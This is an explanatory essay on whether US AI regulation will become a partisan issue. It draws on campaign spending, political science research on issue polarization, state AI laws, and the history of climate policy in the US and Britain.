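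By late June, super PACs that favor safety rules had spent nearly $28 million and pro-industry ones $22 million, according to figures Rogelberg took from Transformer. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI Action, was therefore wrong about elections when he told POGO that "all of the money" was on the side of no regulation. Lobbying totals are harder to split between the two sides, because one company may support some rules and oppose others.

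### Have legislators changed their positions?

There is little sign that campaign money has turned members of Congress against AI rules. Leading the Future supported Representative Jay Obernolte, who introduced the original FRONTIER Act in July, apparently to reward views he already held. It praised him as a legislator who had "already demonstrated leadership" on AI (WFMD).

Since Leading the Future first targeted Bores, policy has mostly moved away from what the group wanted. The White House has taken more interest in regulating frontier models, and OpenAI now supports mandatory federal reviews of the most advanced ones, according to Politico. Carson says pressure from Public First also led OpenAI to distance itself from Leading the Future. In Utah, Republican Doug Fiefia won a state Senate primary after refusing to drop an AI transparency bill that the White House opposed.

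Preemption is the clearest test, because it is what Leading the Future most wants from Congress. Republicans have tried several times to override state AI laws and failed, and none of the three frontier bills now under discussion would override stronger state laws. The crypto industry got its stablecoin law soon after the 2024 election, but Piper (2026), in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC*, argued that crypto's strategy doesn't work for AI. Most voters have no strong feelings about stablecoins, and crypto's donors largely agreed on what they wanted. AI companies are asking for favors on a subject the public already distrusts, and when they attacked one supporter of regulation, other AI funders backed him.

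## How does a new issue come to divide the parties?

Industry money hasn't turned either party against AI regulation so far, but an issue can become partisan without a lobbying campaign. Abortion, for example, once divided people within both parties. Political scientists who have traced how such issues became partisan often find that politicians took sides first and voters followed. They disagree about how readily voters follow and whether politicians intend to divide voters.

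### Leaders first, voters later

Carmines and Stimson (1986), in *On the Structure and Sequence of Issue Evolution*, called the process by which a new issue comes to divide the parties "issue evolution". They argued that most issues never go through it because hardly anyone outside government notices them. When one does, politicians in the two parties first take opposing positions. Voters who pay attention then notice that the parties differ and, if they care about the issue, start to like one party more and the other less. Over the following years, party loyalties line up with views on the issue, as some people change parties and young people choose one for the first time.

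Carmines and Stimson tested this sequence on racial desegregation, using votes in Congress from 1945 to 1980 and 15 surveys of the public. In 1945 Republicans were more liberal on race than Democrats, many of whom came from the South. The gap began to close after the 1958 elections, when liberal Democrats took Senate seats from racially liberal Republicans, and by 1980 Democrats were the more liberal party on race.

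Voters were slower to see a difference between the parties. In a 1960 survey, respondents were asked which party was more likely to make sure Black Americans got fair treatment in jobs and housing. About 23% said the Democrats, 21% said the Republicans and 56% saw no difference. Voters began to tell the parties apart only shortly before the 1964 election. Changes in Senate votes showed up in voters' party loyalties about four years later, and changes in House votes after about two.

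Knowing where the parties stood did not affect people's loyalties unless their feelings about the parties also changed. Race was less prominent in politics in the 1970s, but the divide kept growing, partly because new voters were replacing old ones. These results come from a single issue. The exact delays are uncertain because Carmines and Stimson had to assume that perceptions and feelings stayed the same in years without a survey.

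On abortion, too, members of Congress divided by party before voters did. Adams (1997), in *Abortion*, examined 176 votes in Congress between 1973 and 1994. The parties were only moderately divided in the 1970s, but by the end of the period more than 80% of Democrats were voting pro-choice and about the same share of Republicans were voting pro-life. Among ordinary voters, though, Republicans were more pro-choice than Democrats until the late 1980s. Members of Congress who wanted to please their own party's voters would have moved the other way, so those voters can't have been leading them.

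Voters then divided along party lines too. Among people who opposed abortion in most circumstances, Democrats outnumbered Republicans by 35 percentage points in 1972, but by 1992 Republicans outnumbered Democrats by 18. The public's overall views on abortion barely changed over those two decades, which suggests that many people switched parties rather than changing their views. Adams had no surveys that followed the same people long enough to prove this.

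Most members of Congress kept the same position on abortion throughout their careers, voting that way more than 90% of the time. Adams thinks the parties moved apart mainly because new members replaced old ones. If pro-choice candidates are even slightly more likely than pro-life ones to win as Democrats, and the reverse is true for Republicans, the small advantage adds up over hundreds of seats and many elections. The parties in Congress could split over AI in the same way, even if no member who now supports regulation turns against it.

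An issue is more likely to go through this process if it stays prominent for years and is easy, meaning that people can form an opinion without expert knowledge. Whether chatbots should talk to children is an easy question, but how to license a frontier model is not. That difficulty may protect rules on frontier AI from partisan division for a while. But people who can't judge a technical question also have more reason to rely on their party.

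Voters in 2026 seem about as unsure of where the parties stand on AI as voters in 1960 were on civil rights. In Pew's July survey, 51% agreed with neither party on AI policy. Agreeing with neither party isn't quite the same as seeing no difference between them, but either answer suggests that voters don't yet link the issue to a party.

### Why attentive partisans divide first

John Zaller, another political scientist, used his receive-accept-sample (RAS) model in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) to explain why some voters respond to their leaders sooner than others. *John Zaller's RAS Model*, a Masaryk University course handout, sets out the model's four rules. People who follow an issue closely are more likely to receive messages about it, meaning to come across and understand them. People resist messages that conflict with their political leanings, but only if they know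 enough to notice the conflict. Ideas they have thought about recently come to mind most easily. And they answer survey questions by averaging the ideas that come to mind at that moment.

The chance that a message changes a person's mind is therefore the chance that she receives it multiplied by the chance that she accepts it after receiving it.

Suppose half of each party in the town of Elms and Oaks favors licensing AI models. The Elms' leader then endorses licensing and the Oaks' leader opposes it. Attentive voters have an 80% chance of receiving each leader's message. If they receive one they disagree with, they have a 50% chance of accepting it from their own leader and a 5% chance from the other party's. Inattentive voters have a 20% chance of receiving each message. They often can't tell which party it comes from, so they accept it 40% of the time from their own leader and 30% of the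 time from the other.

Of 100 attentive Elms, 50 favor licensing at first and 50 oppose it. Their leader wins over 50 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 20 of the opponents, and the Oaks' leader turns 50 × 0.8 × 0.05 = 2 of the supporters against it. Support therefore rises from 50 to 68. The other results are calculated the same way.

| Voters | Chance of receiving each message | Elms in favor afterward | Oaks in favor afterward | Gap in points |
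|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive | 80% | 68% | 32% | 36 |
| Inattentive | 20% | 51% | 49% | 2 |

If half the town follows politics, a pollster who reports only party averages will find a 19-point gap between the parties. She will miss the deep split among people who follow politics and the near-agreement among everyone else. Legislators mostly hear from the first group, so they may think the town is more divided than it is.

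If both leaders instead favor licensing, and we count only the message from each voter's own leader, support among attentive voters rises to 70% in both parties. Attentive voters are the quickest to follow their leaders, so they unite fastest in this case, just as they divide fastest when leaders disagree.

Zaller found both patterns in opinion about the Vietnam War, on which leaders broadly agreed at first and later divided. Between 1964 and 1966, moderately informed liberals became more supportive of the war because the case for it was still more prominent. Highly informed liberals turned against it because they had started to hear from antiwar leaders. In *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, a reassessment of his own book, Zaller (2012) argues that this pattern ties people's opinions to the messages they were hearing. Liberals who had thought the war through for themselves would have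 had less reason to move in opposite directions.

More recent surveys fit the model too. In 2008, the gap between Democrats and Republicans was widest among the best-informed voters on issues as different as taxes, abortion, handguns and the war in Iraq. In 2007, when George W. Bush was president, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to call the federal deficit a very important problem. In 2011, under Barack Obama, Republicans were more likely to. The gap was widest among the best-informed voters in both years.

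### How far voters follow their leaders

Well-informed voters may split along party lines because they follow their party's leaders or because they picked the party that already agreed with them. Researchers can tell the difference by interviewing the same people more than once, as in Lenz's *Follow the Leader?* (2012). In the 2000 presidential campaign, George W. Bush proposed letting workers invest part of their Social Security taxes in the stock market, and Al Gore opposed the idea. Voters who learned the candidates' positions during the campaign rarely switched to the candidate they agreed with and were more likely to adopt the view of the candidate they already preferred.

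People can follow a leader only if they know where the leader stands, and many don't. In YouGov's *Informed Voters Should See Psychiatrists* (2012), Lenz describes a poll in which only about 60% of people knew that Obama and the Democrats were more pro-choice than Mitt Romney and the Republicans, even though the parties had been divided on abortion for decades. The parties' positions on licensing AI models would probably take years to become that well known.

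Experiments give stronger evidence that leaders cause opinions to change. For *The Causal Effects of Elite Position-Taking on Voter Attitudes*, Broockman and Butler (2017) persuaded eight state legislators to send constituents letters with randomly assigned contents. Some letters stated the legislator's position on an issue, often a position the constituent was likely to disagree with. In a later telephone survey, people who had received these letters were more likely to share the legislator's view.

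A legislator's letter with a long argument changed no more minds than one with hardly any argument, according to the Benton Institute's *How politicians change voters' minds*. Constituents who still disagreed thought no less of the legislator. In WashU's *Politicians have power to change voters’ minds, study shows* (2014), Butler said he would expect larger effects for presidents and members of Congress, because many voters barely know their state legislators. But the effect could be smaller on issues people have already heard a lot about.

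Arguments may count for less once the parties have split. Druckman, Peterson and Slothuus (2013), in *How Elite Partisan Polarization Affects Public Opinion Formation*, gave people strong and weak arguments about immigration and about drilling for oil and gas. They told some participants which side each party took, and whether the parties were far apart or fairly close. When told the parties were close, people could still favor the stronger argument even if their own party opposed it. When told the parties were far apart, people sided with their own party whichever argument was stronger, and felt more confident in their opinions. If the same is true of AI policy, a good case for testing frontier models will persuade more Republicans and Democrats now than after a split.

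A larger experiment suggests that arguments hold up better than that when a party's leader disagrees with them. Ben Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand published it in 2023 as *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*. They showed 4,531 Americans arguments and evidence on 24 policy issues, and told some of them that their own party's leader, Trump or Joe Biden, took the opposite side. The leaders' positions changed people's opinions, often by more than the arguments did. But the arguments were about as persuasive to people who were told their leader disagreed as to people who weren't.

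Suppose an argument for testing AI models raises support among Republicans by 5 points, and news that Trump opposes testing lowers it by 8. Republicans who hear both end up 3 points less supportive instead of 8. Advocates therefore still have a reason to make their case to voters whose leader opposes them, though they may lose ground overall. This experiment is probably a better guide than the one by Druckman and colleagues, because it covered 24 issues instead of two.

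People also resist their leaders on issues they care about deeply. Zaller describes research by Thomas Carsey and Geoffrey Layman, who followed the same voters as the parties took sides on abortion. Well-informed partisans who didn't consider the issue important tended to adopt their party's position. Among those who did consider it important, some changed their view and others changed parties. Since few Americans put AI first when they vote, most would probably adopt their party's position on it.

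Leaders sometimes hold back because they expect voters to resist. In 1963, John F. Kennedy told a journalist that the United States had no chance of staying in Vietnam, but that he couldn't give it up to the communists and still win re-election. Polls didn't show such a strong commitment to the war, but Kennedy was worried about what voters would think once Republicans had attacked him for losing it. Zaller now believes that politicians follow the opinions they expect voters to form more often than his 1992 book allowed, so a leader's signal to voters is partly a guess about what they will want.

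Opinions that people borrow from a leader may not affect their votes much. Lenz found that voters who adopted their party's position during a campaign gave it little weight when they chose a candidate. If the same holds for AI, Republicans who turn against licensing because Trump does might tell a pollster they oppose it without voting against a senator who supports it. But Zaller points out that Lenz studied only a few cases over short periods, and partisans may come to care more about their party's positions over time.

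### Do people reason to protect their group?

The legal scholar Dan Kahan has another explanation for why well-informed people are so divided. A person's opinion on a national issue has almost no effect on policy, but she can lose the trust of friends and colleagues if they reject her opinion. She has more to gain from agreeing with them than from being right, and she may use her intelligence to find reasons to agree. Kahan calls this identity-protective cognition. On his account, it doesn't happen on an issue as long as people can't tell from a person's opinion which side she is on.

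His best-known test is *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017), written with Ellen Peters and others. They gave 1,111 Americans the results of an invented trial of a skin cream. Among patients who used the cream, 223 got better and 75 got worse. Among those who didn't, 107 got better and 21 got worse. Only 75% of the patients who used the cream improved, compared with 84% of those who didn't, but this is easy to miss because 223 is by far the largest number. People who were good with numbers were more likely to notice that the patients who used the cream did worse.

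Other participants saw the same numbers presented as the results of a ban on carrying concealed handguns. In this version, people who were good with numbers did well mainly when the right answer suited their politics, so liberals and conservatives who were good with numbers disagreed more than those who were not. That result would be discouraging for anyone who hopes that better education about AI will keep the parties from dividing over it.

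Later researchers have had trouble reproducing the finding that numerate people are more biased. Persson and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment and did not find the effect. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large US probability sample.

Critics also question whether such experiments measure loyalty to a group. A conservative who has read several studies that found gun bans ineffective has reason to double-check a table that seems to show they work, just as a liberal who has read studies that found them effective has reason to double-check the opposite result. The two could disagree about the table because they started from different beliefs, even if neither cares what their friends think.

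Kahan's broader claim that people are less critical of evidence that suits their side is safer than his claim that skill with numbers makes this bias worse. Zaller's model can explain the partisan gap among informed voters without the second claim, because attentive people hear more messages and better recognize which side each one comes from.

### What divided state legislators over AI

Most of this research is about voters and older issues. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) studies how state legislators handled AI between 2019 and 2022. It describes four things that can split the parties. The first is how people define the problem, such as whether the complaint about hiring software is secrecy or racial bias. The second is the policy tool, since a duty to notify people divides legislators less than a strict mandate does. The third is which stakeholders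 take part, such as businesses, civil rights groups or academics. The fourth is the existing policy area to which AI becomes attached, because legislators who treat an AI bill as a policing bill can repeat old arguments about policing.

In December 2021, researchers emailed a survey to all 7,355 state legislators they could reach, and 129 offices in 44 states, about 2%, responded. Respondents from both parties wanted action, with 65% of the full sample saying it was better to start regulating AI right away than to wait and 96% saying AI needed careful management. The parties differed more on how to regulate AI and on uses of it that involved older disputes.

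| State legislators' view | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% | 6 |
| Would support a law on data privacy | 70% | 61% | 9 |
| Prefer formal government regulation of AI | 67% | 38% | 29 |
| Risks outweigh benefits in policing | 51% | 18% | 33 |
| Risks outweigh benefits in autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% | 36 |
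| Risks outweigh benefits in automating work | 30% | 18% | 12 |
| Risks outweigh benefits in personalized recommendations | 53% | 48% | 5 |
| Risks outweigh benefits in self-driving cars | 28% | 31% | 3 |

The small gaps are weak evidence that the parties agree. With only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, chance could produce a gap of up to about 18 points, so the survey could miss a real difference of 9 or 12 points. Legislators who answer a survey about AI may also be unusually interested in it. The large gaps are more reliable, and they resemble the one in Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll, where the public was far more divided over military use of AI than over regulation in general.

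Republicans also thought it more important to listen to private companies, while Democrats thought it more important to listen to international bodies. Both parties were about equally willing to hear from academics on AI's ethical risks and on its effects on security and competitiveness.

The researchers then traced how three states passed AI laws. Idaho's 2019 law covers software that estimates how risky it would be to release a defendant before trial. The original bill would have required proof that the software was free of bias. Opponents in the Republican-controlled legislature denied that racial bias was a problem or called it theoretical, and the bill narrowly got out of committee. Its Republican sponsor, Representative Chaney, dropped the requirement and argued for transparency instead. The final version opened the software's documents to public inspection, with no exception for trade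 secrets, and passed unanimously.

The head of the trade association for companies that insure bail bonds helped draft the bill. These companies lose business when courts use software to release defendants without bail. Jacobson and colleagues conclude that an industry threatened by AI can persuade Republicans to support regulation. Supporters also kept the debate from becoming about crime. A witness from the American Civil Liberties Union, for instance, interested legislators who had opposed the bill by describing a lawsuit over Idaho's use of algorithms in Medicaid, the health program for people with low incomes.

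In 2019 Illinois required employers to notify job applicants and get their consent before using AI to analyze their video interviews. The bill passed with support from both parties. Two years later, legislators considered an amendment requiring employers to report the race and ethnicity of their applicants and hires to the state if they relied on AI alone to decide whom to interview in person. The amendment had no enforcement mechanism, and Republican Representative Wheeler defended it as a minimal burden. It passed, but a small group of Republicans in each chamber voted against it.

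Colorado's 2021 law on insurance pricing divided the parties completely, and every Republican voted against it. The law required insurers to test their own systems for unfair discrimination and report the results. Ten insurance associations and two chambers of commerce asked legislators to reject or rewrite the bill. Twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it, and no academics testified.

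A year later, Colorado passed a law that paused purchases of facial recognition systems by police and public schools, and some Republicans who had fought the insurance law voted for it. Racial bias came up again, but as one concern among several. Six academics supported the bill and only two witnesses opposed it, one from a security industry association and one from Clearview AI, which sells facial recognition software. A representative of the state's police chiefs also favored a pause. The bill covered schools as well as police, which made it harder to treat as a dispute about crime.

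Colorado's facial recognition law was stricter than its insurance law but won more Republican support, so strictness alone doesn't explain the votes. The facial recognition law stopped public bodies from buying a product, while the insurance law called for companies to test themselves. How the problem was defined and which stakeholders were involved explain the difference in support better, but the bills differed in so many ways that nobody can say which difference mattered most.

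Jacobson and colleagues call the strategy behind some of these bills subsystem shopping, in which supporters look for the policy area where a bill will meet the least partisan resistance. They also warn that agreement on mild rules may be a "pseudo-consensus", because Democrats may accept a notification rule as a first step toward stricter rules while Republicans accept it as a way to avoid them. In Congress, the two parties could similarly agree to require incident reports from frontier developers and then divide over licensing.

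The study has limits besides its low response rate. It covers only a handful of bills, all of which passed, so it offers little evidence about bills that died because the parties couldn't agree. It also ends in 2022, around the time OpenAI released ChatGPT, when few voters had used a chatbot and AI developers had little organized lobbying in the states. None of the laws dealt with frontier AI. The researchers think that lobbying has since become better coordinated and that the opportunity for bipartisan laws has narrowed.

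### Do leaders divide the public on purpose?

In all of these accounts, an issue can divide the public even if no leader wants it to. Carmines and Stimson argue that leaders act first but don't control what happens next, because politicians send voters so many signals that nobody can predict which will catch on. In Adams's account, the parties can drift apart just because different candidates win. Zaller now gives the leading role to activists and interest groups, who join a party and press it to nominate candidates who share their views, as feminists did with the Democrats in the 1970s and religious conservatives with the Republicans in the 1980s. AI could divide the parties in the same way if groups that care about it joined opposite parties.

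A rival view is that leaders choose polarization because they gain from it. Kunievsky (2025), in *Polarization by Design*, argues this with a mathematical model. In the model, a leader needs majority support for her preferred policy, and her preference may change. She can pay to change people's opinions, but each additional person costs more to persuade than the last.

Suppose the effort a leader needs to shift public opinion is the square of the number of percentage points she moves it. If 90% of the public supports licensing AI models and she later decides to scrap it, bringing support down to 50% takes 40² = 1,600 units of effort. If only 55% support it, that takes 5² = 25. A leader who expects to change her mind is therefore better off with an almost evenly divided public. Kunievsky argues that easier persuasion, including by AI, would push the public toward an even split faster under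 such a leader.

The result can reverse when two rivals take turns in power. A divided public is also easy for the next leader to win over, so each leader has a reason to build a majority too large for the other to overturn. The model doesn't show which effect is stronger in practice, because it contains no data about real politicians. It also counts a public as polarized when it splits evenly, even if the two parties have the same mix of opinions.

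The political scientist Frances Lee has found more direct evidence that politicians gain from conflict. She argues in *Insecure Majorities* (2016) that when either party could win the next election, the party out of power has a reason to refuse deals, because helping to pass popular laws makes its opponents look competent. She had earlier found that senators divided more along party lines once a president took up an issue, even on subjects with little ideological content, such as space and science.

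If each party thinks it could win the next election, the one out of power has the incentive Lee describes. Opposing AI regulation outright would be risky for Republican leaders, since more than half of their voters want more of it. They could instead say they favor safety and vote against a Democratic bill over details that few voters follow, and many Republican voters would probably side with their leaders.

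## What happened when climate change became a party issue?

Climate change is now one of the most partisan issues in American politics. In a Pew survey in March 2026, 87% of Democrats and 31% of Republicans supported more federal action on it, according to Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026). The gap has been at least 51 points throughout the decade that Pew has asked the question. Yet in 2008 both parties' presidential candidates promised to limit greenhouse gases.

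### From campaign promises to party-line votes

In August 1988 George H. W. Bush, the Republican candidate for president, promised to answer the greenhouse effect with "the White House effect" and to host an international conference on the environment. As president he signed the United Nations climate treaty in 1992, and the Senate approved it that October with almost no opposition. His administration had insisted that the treaty contain no binding limits on emissions, which made it easy to support.

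Senators of both parties were just as united against binding limits. In July 1997 they voted 95–0 to warn the president not to sign any agreement that would seriously harm the economy, or that would set limits for rich countries but not for developing countries over the same period. The resolution was sponsored by Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Nebraska Republican. That December, negotiators in Kyoto adopted a protocol that bound only rich countries. Bill Clinton's administration signed it but never sent it to the Senate, and George W. Bush rejected it in 2001.

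Conservatives had been organizing against climate policy since the early 1990s. *The Politicization of Climate Change and Polarization in the American Public's Views* (McCright and Dunlap, 2011) describes how think tanks with money from oil and coal companies disputed the evidence for global warming, and how Republican leaders joined them after winning control of Congress in 1994. Some Republicans still favored limits. In 2003 six of them voted for John McCain and Joe Lieberman's bill to cap emissions, which failed in the Senate by 43 votes to 55. In the 2008 presidential race, both McCain and Barack Obama proposed a cap-and-trade system, in which the government limits total emissions and companies buy and sell permits to emit.

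The House passed a cap-and-trade bill on June 26, 2009, by 219 votes to 212. Eight Republicans voted for it and 44 Democrats against it. Democrats and their allies held 60 Senate seats for part of the following year, enough to end a filibuster, but several of these senators represented states that produced coal or oil. In July 2010, Senate Democratic leaders abandoned the effort without holding a vote.

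A month earlier, Representative Bob Inglis of South Carolina had lost a Republican primary runoff by more than two to one. He had voted against the cap-and-trade bill, but he accepted that people were warming the planet and had proposed a carbon tax. Inglis later said that his position on climate was the heresy his voters found hardest to forgive. He had also voted for the unpopular bank rescue of 2008, so climate may not have cost him his seat. Five of the eight Republicans who had voted for the House bill ran for the House again in 2010, and all five won. After Inglis's defeat, his colleagues may have overestimated the political risk of supporting action on climate change, but legislators who fear a primary have little reason to test that risk.

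By 2022 no Republican in either chamber would vote for the Democrats' main climate bill, the Inflation Reduction Act. It passed the Senate 51–50, with Vice President Harris breaking the tie, and the House 220–207. The law put roughly $370 billion into clean energy and other climate measures. Democrats used the budget procedure that avoids the filibuster, so the law relied mainly on tax credits and grants and set almost no limits on emissions.

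Republicans used the same procedure to undo much of it. In July 2025, with no Democratic votes, Congress ended the tax credits for buying electric cars and began to phase out those for wind and solar power. On February 12, 2026, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) withdrew its endangerment finding, the 2009 conclusion that greenhouse gases endanger public health, and repealed every federal greenhouse gas standard for vehicles. EPA's *What They Are Saying* (2026) calls this the largest act of deregulation in American history and estimates the savings at more than $1.3 trillion.

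The agency justified the repeal with legal arguments and did not attack the science, according to *5 highlights in EPA's big climate rollback* (Guillén and Chemnick, 2026). That could make the repeal harder to reverse. If the courts agree that the Clean Air Act doesn't let the agency regulate vehicles' greenhouse gases, a later president will need a new law from Congress to restore the standards. The agency has also repealed some of the carbon limits on power plants. Challenges to both repeals were still before the courts on November 19, according to *GHG Emission Standards Face Federal Court Tests* (Jones, 2026).

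### How the gap between voters grew

Gallup regularly asks Americans whether the effects of global warming have already begun. The table shows the share in each party who said yes. The figures up to 2010 come from McCright and Dunlap's analysis of ten Gallup polls, and those for 2026 come from Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S*.

| Year | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
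|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 60% | 49% | 11 |
| 2004 | 57% | 42% | 15 |
| 2007 | 70% | 46% | 24 |
| 2009 | 68% | 32% | 36 |
| 2010 | 70% | 29% | 41 |
| 2026 | 82% | 28% | 54 |

Republicans moved about twice as far as Democrats between 2001 and 2010. Since then the Republican figure has hardly changed, and the gap has grown because more Democrats say yes. The sharpest drop among Republicans was from 42% in March 2008 to 32% in March 2009. The House did not vote on cap-and-trade until June 2009, so the drop can't have been a reaction to the bill's passage. Obama had just taken office, but the country was also in a deep recession, and people who fear for their jobs may not want to hear about a problem that is expensive to fix.

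The parties are even further apart on what causes warming. In 2001, 72% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans blamed pollution from human activities. By 2026 the figures were 90% and 28%, and the gap had grown from 20 points to 62. The share of all Americans who blamed human activities was 61% in 2001 and 64% in 2026, although it fell to 50% in between. As with abortion, the parties diverged while overall public opinion ended up close to where it began. Gallup interviews different people each year, so its polls can't show how many Republicans changed their minds and how many left the party.

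When McCright and Dunlap combined the ten polls, they found a 19-point gap between Democrats and Republicans without a college degree and a 34-point gap between those with one. The contrast was sharper when they compared people by how well they said they understood global warming. Democrats who said they understood it very well were more likely than other Democrats to say its effects had begun (79% versus 62%), while Republicans who said they understood it very well were less likely to say so than other Republicans (37% versus 44%).

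These differences remained after the researchers controlled for age, income, religion and other characteristics. The pattern fits Zaller's account of why attentive partisans divide first. But Gallup asked people to rate their own understanding rather than testing it, and some may have felt well informed because they already had a firm opinion.

Guber (2013), in *A Cooling Climate for Change*, compared Gallup polls from 1990, 2000 and 2010 and likewise found that voters divided by party only as they became familiar with their leaders' positions. The divide over global warming was especially clear, even compared with those over other social, economic and political problems. This is evidence against the idea that climate became partisan only because the parties were moving apart on everything, though Antonio and Brulle (2011), in *The Unbearable Lightness of Politics*, are surely right that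 the wider polarization played a part.

### Who persuaded Republicans to doubt the science?

The best-known answer is that industry funded efforts to cast doubt on climate science. In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway used archives, including internal tobacco-company documents, to follow a few prominent physicists over several decades. Some of them had helped the tobacco industry question the dangers of smoking and later questioned global warming. McCright notes in *Social Bases of Climate Change* (2009) that most of the scientists who rejected the mainstream view benefited from ties to fossil-fuel associations and conservative think tanks.

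The sociologist Robert Brulle found from tax records that 91 organizations opposed to climate policy had a combined income of about $900 million a year between 2003 and 2010. This was the groups' whole income, and many of them also worked on taxes, schools or health care, though newspapers often reported it as spending on climate denial. Justin Farrell, another sociologist, analyzed what 164 such organizations wrote between 1993 and 2013 and found that those with corporate funding were more likely to produce polarizing texts.

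Archives and tax records are good evidence of who paid and what they hoped to achieve, but they don't show how many voters changed their minds as a result, because most people never read a think tank's report. If the campaign affected public opinion, it probably did so through politicians and the news.

Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, found that conservatives who followed the news more closely were more skeptical about climate change. Following the news made no difference to their views on evolution, another subject on which many conservatives reject the scientific consensus. A general distrust of science would not explain this difference. Politicians often argue about the climate but rarely mention evolution, so their rhetoric is a more likely cause.

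Tesler also found that opinion varied with the supply of political messages over time, between countries and in an experiment. Together, these three kinds of evidence are more convincing than any one alone. But conservatives who follow the news hear from Republican senators, talk-show hosts and scientists with industry ties, so it is hard to tell which of them they believed.

Merkley and Stecula (2020) argue in *Party Cues in the News* that Democratic leaders caused much of the skepticism about climate change by making it sound like their party's cause. They combined nearly 200 polls into a yearly measure of skepticism from 1986 to 2014 and a quarterly one from 2001, and used software to track what politicians said about climate in the news. Changes in skepticism, including among Republicans, tended to follow party leaders' messages, especially those from Democrats. Their earlier work had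 found that Democrats appeared in climate coverage more often than Republicans did. A voter could therefore learn to associate the issue with Democrats without hearing a Republican deny the science.

The order of events doesn't prove that the Democrats' messages were responsible. Democrats talk about climate most when Congress or a summit is considering new limits, which is also when industries and Republican leaders campaign hardest against them. The quarterly series has only 56 points, too few to separate these influences with much confidence. Merkley and Stecula therefore also showed party cues to 3,000 Americans in an experiment. An experiment can show that a cue changes answers, but they recruited participants through a website for small paid tasks, and the effect of reading one message may not last.

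The response to Al Gore's *An Inconvenient Truth* doesn't fit the backlash theory very well. Gore, a former Democratic vice president, released the film in May 2006, and it is probably the most famous climate message from any Democrat. In March 2007, 46% of Republicans told Gallup that warming had begun, compared with 45% before the film. The figure fell later, but if Democratic messages alone had driven Republicans away, we would expect it to have fallen sooner.

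The explanations are compatible, and the most plausible history combines them all. Companies and think tanks supplied Republican leaders with arguments and experts, those leaders had a reason to use them once Democrats proposed costly rules, and voters learned from both parties which side to take. The evidence is strongest for the claim that voters followed their parties. Nobody has managed to measure how much Republican leaders would have doubted the science without industry's help.

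### Did polarization stop Congress from acting?

The 95–0 vote in 1997 is evidence against blaming inaction on polarization, because the public was much less divided then than it is now. In *Carbon Captured* (2020), a study of the United States, Norway and Australia, the political scientist Matto Mildenberger attributes inaction to what he calls the double representation of polluting industries. Their owners have influence in parties of the right and their workers' unions in parties of the left, so the industries keep a place in government whoever wins an election.

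Much in American history supports his view. In 1993 Clinton proposed a tax on the energy content of fuels while Democrats controlled both chambers. It died in the Senate after Democrats from energy states, led by David Boren of Oklahoma, refused to accept it. In 1997 Byrd was protecting West Virginia's coal miners. And if the 44 House Democrats who opposed the 2009 bill had supported it, it would have passed easily without any Republican votes.

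Polluters' influence in both parties had made limits difficult from the beginning, but polarization made these allies of industry more powerful. In 2022 Democrats had exactly 50 senators and could expect no help from Republicans, so any one Democrat could stop the bill or demand changes to it. Joe Manchin of West Virginia, whose family owned a coal business, had already made them drop a plan to reward electric utilities that added clean power and charge those that didn't. If eleven Republicans had been willing to negotiate, Democrats could have passed an ordinary bill without him.

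Democrats eventually passed the largest climate law in American history on their own, so one party's support can be enough, but the next majority could easily dismantle it. Much of the money went to factories in Republican districts, though the local jobs protected the law less than its supporters had hoped. In August 2024, eighteen House Republicans asked their Speaker not to repeal all the tax credits. Nearly all of those still in the House a year later voted for the law that ended many of the credits. Some credits survived, including those for nuclear power and batteries, and companies kept the plants they had already built.

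The vehicle standards were even more vulnerable, because the EPA could repeal them without a vote in Congress. States with their own rules have also faced federal opposition. In June 2026, the federal government sued California's air regulator, according to *GHG Emission Standards Face Clean Air Act Tests* (Jones, 2026).

### How Britain's consensus held, and then broke

In October 2008 British members of Parliament approved the Climate Change Act by 463 votes to 3. It required the government to cut emissions to 80% below their 1990 level by 2050 and to set five-year limits, called carbon budgets, more than a decade in advance. It also created an independent committee to advise on them. David Cameron's Conservatives, then in opposition, wanted voters to see them as a greener party and had pressed for a strong law. They kept the law when they took power in 2010, and in 2019 another Conservative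 government raised the target to net zero, meaning that Britain would remove as much greenhouse gas as it emitted. Emissions have fallen to about half their 1990 level, and Britain's last coal-fired power station closed in 2024.

The consensus may not explain all of this, because Britain had closed most of its coal mines before 2008 and few MPs had miners to protect. Under Mildenberger's theory, climate policy would have been easier to pass there even if the parties had disagreed more.

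The agreement lasted about fifteen years. In 2023 a Conservative prime minister, Rishi Sunak, postponed the ban on new gasoline and diesel cars. Two years later Kemi Badenoch, by then the party's leader, promised to repeal the Climate Change Act. *Badenoch makes false claims in attack on Climate Change Act* (Ward, 2025) disputes claims she made in support of repeal. On June 24, 2026, the House of Commons voted 329 to 93 for a carbon budget that requires cutting emissions by about 87% by 2038–42. TheyWorkForYou's *Draft Carbon Budget Order 2026* (2026) lists 85 Conservatives and six members of Reform UK, a party to their right, among the opponents. No MP from either party voted in favor.

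On November 27 Badenoch announced that nobody could stand as a Conservative candidate without promising to support repeal (Self, 2026, *Badenoch orders Tory candidates to sign ‘covenant’ on leaving ECHR*). Under the Conservative Party's *Candidates Covenant*, members who break the promise may be removed from the list of approved candidates. Primary voters in South Carolina removed a Republican who wanted a carbon tax, whereas British Conservatives have written the penalty into their party's rules. The party once competed to be greener, but it would no longer accept a candidate who insisted on keeping the policy it held in 2008.

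Still, the British law has lasted 18 years, 14 of them under Conservative-led governments, while the main American tax credits lasted about three. The Act survived its first change of government, when a new law is most at risk, because both parties had supported it at the start. After that, its survival depended on the parties continuing to agree, since a British government with a majority can repeal almost anything.

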